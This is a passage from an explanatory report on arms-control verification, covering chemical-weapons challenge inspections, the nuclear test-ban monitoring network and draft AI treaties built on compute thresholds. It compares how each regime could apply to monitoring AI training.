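Once inside, the inspectors work under rules called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can let inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

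### Why no state has requested one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. As of December 2026, no later request is known. The United States has publicly accused several members of violations but has never requested a challenge inspection.

The risks for the accuser probably explain much of this. To justify its request, it may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site. The accused has up to five days between notice and access to clean up, and if inspectors then found nothing, it would seem to have been cleared. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories.

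States have also found easier methods. Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and Germany did the same after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine. A state that invites inspectors to its own territory does not have to force an inspection on another state, but the inspectors cannot see what is inside the suspect's factory.

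Many members have neglected the practical arrangements for challenge inspections. By May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. There is little evidence for Wasil and colleagues' claim that challenge inspections were among the powers crucial to making these agreements effective. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, but it did not deter Syria, and nobody requested one there.

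### Trade limits and technical help

The treaty gives states two material reasons to join, which are trade in chemicals and help from other members. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. To export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, a member must get a certificate from that state's government about how they will be used. Members also promise each other the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and assistance if they are attacked with chemical weapons. The OPCW trains chemists, emergency workers and officials, mostly from poorer countries.

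The trade limits had some effect in the United States. During the Senate's debate in 1997, the chemical industry's trade association lobbied for ratification and warned that staying out could cost its members hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The support of companies that faced inspection is perhaps the most encouraging part of this history for anyone who hopes to win over AI developers.

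It is much harder to say how far the two inducements explain the rise from 87 members in 1997 to 193. Many states had no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, so joining required almost nothing of them. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Egypt and Israel both have substantial chemical industries, but the loss of trade has not outweighed their security concerns. Syria did not join until 2013, and its reason was different. It was under Russian and American pressure and wanted to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

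An AI treaty that limited chip exports to non-members would have more leverage than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because far fewer countries make advanced chips than make chemicals. But it would need a special rule for Taiwan, the main producer, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

### Syria and Russia

Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its declaration was incomplete. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN, Western Countries* reported that from 2019 the government failed to resolve 20 questions about its arsenal. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. Russia disputed the findings and used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria.

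The OPCW's conference, where nobody has a veto, could still act, and in April 2021 it took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received this penalty before, and it came four years after the attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government still did not cooperate.

Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration, but they could prove they were right only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened the country to them. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad shared information about a site with undeclared items. According to the OPCW (2026), inspectors had to postpone their visit until 2026 because the Syrian authorities could not guarantee their security. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the agency announced the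 discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026. The agency also has reason to believe that Syria had 100 sites beyond those it declared. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored.

Russia can use its veto to protect itself. The United States has determined that Russian forces used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accuses Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". Wasil and colleagues note that in 2024 the OPCW judged the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official investigation. Later that year, experts invited by Ukraine confirmed that samples from the front contained riot-control gas, which the treaty bans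 in warfare, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the head of the secretariat reminded members that the secretariat cannot open an investigation until states act.

Other members have punished Russia in Council elections. Russia lost its seat in 2023, and the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 it failed to win one for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes. Poland and Estonia won instead. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), Russia's envoy complained that states with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats. He has an obvious motive to complain, but a bloc of that size would matter because 14 of the 41 members can block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. An AI council that voted out the United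 States or China might quickly lose that country as a member. Guaranteed seats would prevent this, and Wasil and colleagues suggest them for the leading AI powers.

### From chemical plants to data centres

An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting system with few changes. Companies would report to a national authority, which would report to the treaty's secretariat. National AI safety institutes could collect the companies' declarations. There are far fewer AI developers than chemical manufacturers, so inspectors could visit every large training site each year instead of sampling a small share.

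The procedure for updating the schedules is also worth copying. If the Council recommends a technical change and no member objects within 90 days, the change takes effect without a new round of ratifications. Members used a version of this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after a Novichok agent was used in the Salisbury attack. That is quick for a treaty, but a compute threshold for AI could become outdated in the same period.

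Managed access would need a thorough redesign. A chemical company can cover its computers and log them off because the evidence is in its tanks and pipes, whereas a data centre's computers are themselves the evidence. The rule on samples is a better model, since it lets inspectors use an instrument to check one narrow point without learning the rest of the recipe. An AI equivalent might be software that both sides have examined and that reports only whether a training run exceeded the agreed limit. The five days between notice and access would also have to be shortened. Inspectors at the gate would notice trucks taking chips away, but in that time a developer could copy its weights elsewhere over a network and delete the local files.

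Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, doubt that the treaty tradition suits AI. They argue that it works for capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, while AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes. They cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which finds that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. The chemical treaty offers a partial answer, because its drafters dealt with chemicals such as phosgene, which is both a weapon and a raw material, by banning a purpose rather than a substance. But no test can establish that a model is harmless as confidently as a laboratory can establish whether a sample contains sarin, because the danger depends on who uses the model and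 what they connect it to.

Shaw and colleagues would rather bring AI developers, governments and weapons experts together before the technology becomes established in military use. More than 100 people attended their first conference in California in April 2026, and a second is due in April 2027. Such meetings can take place alongside work on a treaty. In the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons ban, governments and companies staged trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors needed to see and which information owners needed to keep confidential. AI developers could run similar trials in their data centres now.

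It helped the chemical negotiators that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, which had become expensive to guard and of doubtful military use. Negotiators cannot create that advantage by design, and neither the United States nor China regards its most advanced AI as a burden of doubtful military use.

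## Nuclear test monitoring: a network that works without a treaty in force

Inspectors need permission to enter a reactor or a chemical plant, but instruments thousands of kilometres away can record a nuclear explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, military or civil, relies mainly on such instruments. The treaty has never entered into force, yet most of its monitoring system has been running for years.

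Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva at a conference that decides by consensus, which allowed India to block the draft in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes this as an unusual end to the negotiations. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty (CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026).

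States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and have announced fewer than a dozen since. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, credits verification for the decline in his *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026). He probably overstates its effect, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992.

### Four kinds of sensor

The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of construction:

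| Facility | What it records or does | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratory | Analyses samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |

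An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. The waves reach each station at a different time, and software uses the differences to calculate where they began. But a large chemical explosion shakes the ground much as a nuclear one does. Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear, by detecting radioactive xenon that leaks through cracks in the rock. Analysts then use weather models to trace the gas to its source.

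The stations send their data, about 36 gigabytes a day, almost immediately to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software combines the signals into probable events, and analysts check the results. The centre then sends the raw data and its analysis to the states that have signed the treaty. Those states decide what the evidence means, and the centre does not accuse anyone of testing.

### A provisional secretariat since 1997

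In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the verification system before the treaty took effect. Every signatory belongs to it, whether or not it has ratified. Its Provisional Technical Secretariat began work in Vienna in March 1997 and is usually called the CTBTO, the name of the future organisation. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff, two-thirds of them in verification. Its budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, which is more than the OPCW spends on chemical weapons.

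This arrangement lets states cooperate on a treaty they refuse to ratify. China and Russia both host stations, though neither is bound by the treaty. In 2025 the secretariat certified a new Chinese infrasound station and trained Russian station operators at Dubna.

However, the cooperation has weak legal foundations. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement or arrangement for their stations. The US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking access to data from its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. Funding is also a problem, as the secretariat had collected only about 84 per cent of 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier.

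The treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections, but these cannot formally begin until it enters into force. The secretariat keeps a roster of 140 trained stand-in inspectors and planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026. Once the treaty is in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's own Executive Council stops it.

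Signatories to an AI convention could copy the Preparatory Commission by funding a technical staff at once. The staff could test instruments, train people and agree on data formats while parliaments debate ratification, and it would remain in place even if ratification never came.

### The 44 states

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. At the end of 2025, 35 of these ratifications were in place. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still counted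 nine missing states in October 2026.

The rule gives each of the 44 states a veto. Even if each were 98 per cent likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 41 per cent. In practice, each state's decision can influence the others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has argued that China would probably ratify if the United States did, and that this would encourage other holdouts. One ratification could therefore lead to several more, but each refusal also gives the other holdouts an excuse. The states that have ratified can hold conferences to urge the rest to do so, and held the fourteenth in September 2025, but they cannot waive the rule.

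The drafters had a reason to require ratification by listed states, since a test ban without the main nuclear powers would restrain few of the states that test. An AI convention without the United States and China would have the same defect. But the list was too long. It included Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo because they had nuclear reactors, though their ratifications have little bearing on whether anyone tests a bomb. A list of indispensable AI states should be as short as possible. It should also have an expiry date, because the group of leading AI states could change much faster than the group of nuclear powers. After that date, the members could bring the treaty into force among themselves.

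### What the network recorded in North Korea

North Korea has carried out all the nuclear tests announced since 2006, and the network detected every one. The figures in the table come from the CTBTO, Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009) and the Arms Control Association. An increase of one in magnitude means seismic waves ten times as large.

| Test | Magnitude | Detection |
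|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 stations, location narrowed to 880 km² |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 stations, 265 km² |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 stations, 181 km² |
| 6 January 2016 | Slightly under 5.0 | Seismic detection |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 25 stations in the first automatic detection |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 36 stations in the first automatic detection, more than 100 facilities in all |

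The improvement in locating tests matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. The area estimated in 2006 would barely have fitted within that limit, while the area estimated in 2013 was less than a fifth of it. The improvement came partly from new stations and partly from larger explosions.

The network is also fast. In 2013 signatories had data before North Korea announced its test. After the 2017 test they received the raw data at once and a first analysis after about an hour, which the centre refined within four hours and again within six (CTBTO). The centre first estimated the magnitude at 5.8 and later revised it to 6.1. Proving that an explosion was nuclear takes longer. Stations in Japan and Russia found xenon from the 2013 test only about eight weeks afterwards, and no station found any after the 2009 test.

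### A disputed explosion in China

The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A state might conduct a smaller test undetected. On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had set off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, a method known as decoupling. China called the accusation groundless, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

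*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had registered two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, and that nobody could determine their cause from this data alone.

A little arithmetic shows why. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use a rule of thumb such as

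m ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. A yield of 500 tonnes gives a magnitude of about 4.2. American officials put the 2020 event at 2.75, which corresponds to about 5 tonnes, although the rule becomes unreliable for such small explosions. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, a cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it is. The real yield could then have been 100 to 200 tonnes. The American claim is therefore possible, but a minor earthquake would explain the same signal.

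An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified the treaty that would allow one. President Trump has said that the United States will resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

### Raw data for every member

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, examined the 2020 event independently and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could therefore assess a dispute between two nuclear powers for itself. The CTBT's data-sharing rule gives every signatory some of the same ability, because each may receive the whole network's raw measurements as well as the centre's conclusions. A signatory therefore does not have to trust the United States, China or even the secretariat.

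Raw data is of little use to a government without seismologists. The secretariat therefore gives national data centres free software and computers, and in 2025 it trained around 560 people. Since 2022 it has helped 17 states set up or revive such centres. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, and researchers also use it to study whales and the climate.

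The network can also clear a country suspected of secret testing. Rudaw reported that in April 2026 Floyd rejected social media claims that two earthquakes in Iran in 2024 had been secret nuclear tests.

It is unclear how much these benefits have increased membership. Somalia signed the treaty in 2023 and opened a data centre with the secretariat's help two years later, which suggests that the benefits attract some small states. India and Pakistan have still not signed. An AI body would also find it harder to share all its data, because raw records from an AI data centre could reveal how a developer trains its models, while a seismometer in Australia reveals almost nothing about Australian companies.

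### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

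No seismologist had calculated either number of visits, three or seven. If 50 seismic events a year looked suspicious and one of them was a bomb, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. They would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but seven visits would still leave considerable doubt. Each government was deciding how much doubt and how much foreign access it could tolerate, and the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy.

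They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. It did not cover underground tests, which the nuclear powers continued for decades.

The two governments were thus willing to ban only the tests they could detect. Better instruments eventually made a wider ban possible. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing the methods that the CTBT's drafters adopted in 1996.

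### Daley's three warnings for AI

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, and a joint secretariat would check records of chip use. Daley assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. He concedes that a government has no reason to join if it expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead.

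He first warns that the information needed to check compliance is mixed with secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site holds, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying more effective. An analyst with a powerful AI system could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data to work out a laboratory's schedule. A state would also have to consider what future systems might extract from the records it hands over today.

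A last warning is that politicians decide which error rates are "adequate", even though the rates themselves can be measured. Opponents of a test ban long treated decoupling as proof that a ban could not be verified, while supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be to do in secret. Daley expects similar arguments about training runs split between several data centres.

He thinks these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads states to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear. The quarrel over the 2020 event supports part of this account, since the United States raised an ambiguous signal just after repeating its threat to resume testing. But the test-ban negotiators eventually agreed on a text, so states can break the cycle.

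Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer to whether a state is complying from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. He also wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work over two decades, but Daley wants the tests to run in short cycles.

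### Middle powers as verifiers

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, proposes that states without frontier developers supply much of the verification. An inspector from a country with its own frontier companies might be lenient with them or steal from their rivals. Australia has no such companies. It rescued the CTBT in 1996, hosts 21 of the network's facilities, the third most of any country, and has an office for its nuclear and chemical treaty obligations. The article suggests that this office and Australia's AI Safety Institute design a research programme together and test instruments in some of the country's 160 data centres.

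The obvious difficulty is that Australia is a US ally, and the article acknowledges that Beijing would not trust it as much as Washington would. An Australian inspector might have no commercial use for a Chinese laboratory's secrets but could still pass them to an ally. Including inspectors from countries that China trusts would reduce the problem. The argument is more convincing for developing and testing equipment, because each power could take it apart before accepting it.

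### Is there a seismometer for AI?

Seismic monitoring works because nobody can stop an explosion from sending a shock wave through the ground to instruments in other countries. The wave's shape gives some indication of what caused it. Satellites can help find a big data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or serving users.

Electricity use is the most promising way to detect AI training so far. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that power consumption patterns can help distinguish training from other computation. But the method needs detailed measurements from the site, which the owner would have to permit. An operator could perhaps blur the pattern by running other work at the same time, much as an underground cavity muffles a nuclear test. As of December 2026, no known instrument can identify a training run from abroad without the host's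 cooperation.

If governments banned only what they could already detect, they would probably start with training runs at very large, known sites. Developers could then shift to work the treaty did not cover, as the nuclear powers did after 1963. They could split a run among smaller data centres, or give a finished model more computing time for each answer, which Daley notes can add capabilities without another training run.

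## Two draft treaties built on compute thresholds

Most draft AI treaties set a compute threshold for training runs and apply to any developer who wants to cross it. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, would forbid the largest runs. But one from the Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, would allow them as long as government testers were satisfied.

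*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was a forerunner of both drafts. It had fourteen articles and two thresholds. States would regulate systems that took more than 10²¹ FLOP to develop and ban those that took more than 10²⁴. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and would negotiate later about an agency to enforce them. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so states would have had to withdraw every existing model above the upper threshold, of which there were between 50 and 100 by mid-2025.

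### What MIRI's agreement would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban everyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build such a system safely, which could take decades. Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so the draft regulates compute instead.

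| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The agreement's technical staff could grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and similar work. Anyone who broke the compute limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to argue about intent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, defines its ban by purpose.

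The thresholds are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the ban's limit. Training a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens would exceed that limit 120 times over. By the usual formula, even a model with 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer, would reach the monitoring threshold after about 210 billion tokens and the ban's limit after about 21 trillion. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and that the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

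In the monitored band, a developer would have to show the staff all its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A company in Paris or Bangalore would therefore need American and Chinese permission to train a model far smaller than those its customers already use.

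### How long sixteen chips would take

The draft also limits how much hardware anyone may keep outside the system. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used to train models. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or if they work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

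An owner with exactly 16 H100s stays outside the rules. The time such an owner needs for a training run is

t = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the compute of the run, n the number of chips, s the top speed of one chip and u the share of that speed that the run achieves. An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and 10²² FLOP takes them about 631,000 seconds.

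| Threshold | 8-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training of older models) | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (general ban) | 2 years | 4 years |

Two years is a long time to keep a secret project running, and a competitor with legal access to better models would have little reason to try. The limit on older models is much weaker, because somebody with 16 unregistered chips could take a model released before the agreement, train it further and pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

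The number format used to count operations affects how much computation a threshold represents. Under MIRI's draft, a developer counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the count. Miotti counted 32-bit operations, so his 10²⁴ operations may not be the same amount of computation as MIRI's 10²⁴.

### Gathering the chips and restricting research

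Each member would have 120 days from entry into force to find all the covered clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the staff had certified their destruction.

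Companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, mainly running existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a few hundred chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, yet their own threshold is 16. They mention a more gradual timetable, which would give owners of the largest sites ten days to comply and those with more than 10,000 chips another thirty. This would match what intelligence services can do at first, but it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

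The draft's most unusual provisions restrict research. Members would prohibit or closely supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned topics. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and governments would track where former AI researchers work.

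The draft puts the number of researchers at the leading AI companies at about 5,000, which makes such tracking conceivable. But the line between improving an application and improving general capabilities is unclear. A better method for training a medical model, for example, may also work on a general one. A special division of the treaty's staff would have to rule on such cases, and scientists would have good reason to avoid research anywhere near the line. The United States would also face a constitutional question. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the doctrine that privately developed nuclear knowledge is classified from the moment of its discovery, but US courts have never settled whether the government may do this.

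### Two powers or fifteen

The two versions of MIRI's draft give the agency very different governing structures. In the November 2025 paper, an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general does the daily work. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China can also amend the agreement by themselves, so another country that joined could later be bound by terms it had never ratified.

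*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, all modelled on those of the OPCW. The Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The secretariat's director-general can change a compute threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

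The difference matters most for challenge inspections. A simple majority of the 15-member Council could order one, and no state would have a veto. In the two-power version, the United States and China must both agree, so each could block inspections on its own territory. If either did so, the agreement would depend on each side's own intelligence services, which are meant to work alongside the inspectors. The two governments would probably find this version easier to accept, but its inspectors could do little in a dispute between them.

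The website version also suggests a way to include Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but hosts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Members could make a similar arrangement for chip factories. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the people who drafted the text are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### Starting slowly, leaving and staying out

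Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, and they outline one possible path in six stages. First, the United States and China would jointly declare that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals, and would begin tracking chips. Second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would not negotiate limits until the third stage, when they would also test ways to verify them. The full agreement would follow in the fourth stage, and the last two cover preparing for superintelligence and then building it. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never followed, because they amount to a modest monitoring arrangement of the kind several governments say they want.

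Leaving the treaty would be much harder than leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and meanwhile hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop a state from leaving with its equipment intact, as North Korea did with its reactors. However, a government determined to build superintelligence would hardly surrender its chips first, and Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. They mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

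Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that have not joined, although those states could still rent monitored computing capacity in member states. If credible evidence showed that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" once other means had failed or if time was short. These include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that took such action would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

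This is legally the weakest part of the draft, because the members of a treaty cannot waive an outsider's right not to be bombed. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence against an armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack. The clause could also discourage states from joining. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in a few declared places, where they are easier to disable if a member cheats. A government that feared for its data centres, as Iran fears for its nuclear sites, could cite the treaty's own text as a reason to stay out.

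### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals of the previous two years and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Unlike MIRI's draft, which has finished articles, this proposal is a list of provisions. The treaty would cover both civilian and military models.

A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to let evaluators from an AI safety institute or another public body test it at intervals during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms would examine the developer's security and management. The institute could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below an agreed level. If the institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development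 paused. Cloud companies would check who their customers were and report how much compute each used.

The treaty does not specify a threshold in FLOP. The institutes would set the figure, decide how to calculate it and revise it as methods changed. Revisions would not need a new round of ratifications, but governments would be signing without knowing whom the treaty covered. The treaty also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, whereas several other proposals would let a joint project train models forbidden to everyone else.

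National loyalties are another difficulty. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so every other member would have to accept its results. In practice, the American and Chinese governments would each judge their own countries' companies. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations shared the usual tasks of one.

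The conditional treaty's effect depends heavily on how institutes interpret "unacceptable" risk. Nuclear regulators can用 a number to define it. The United States, for instance, aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers damage. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model, whose test results may change when the tester rewords a question, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless want developers to bear the burden of convincing institutes that the risk is acceptable. An institute that took this literally would have to stop every frontier model, which would turn the conditional treaty into a halt, while an institute that waited for proof of danger might never stop any.

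| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 16 H100s for hardware | A compute figure that AI safety institutes set and revise |
| What follows | Monitoring, then a ban | Audits, then a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Intrusiveness | Inspectors at chip sites, review of code and data, interviews with researchers | Testers inside the developer, reports from cloud companies, inspections |
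| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus | AI safety institutes, with each state enforcing the result |
| What a state gives up | New frontier models, some AI research and free use of its chips | The freedom to finish a model that testers reject, and some secrecy |

MIRI's agreement would require far more of states, but inspectors would have the fairly simple task of checking whether a forbidden training run is taking place. The conditional treaty would be easier to sign, but states would find it harder to obey because they would have to stop a project after their companies had spent most of the money, when the model looked most powerful.

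### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

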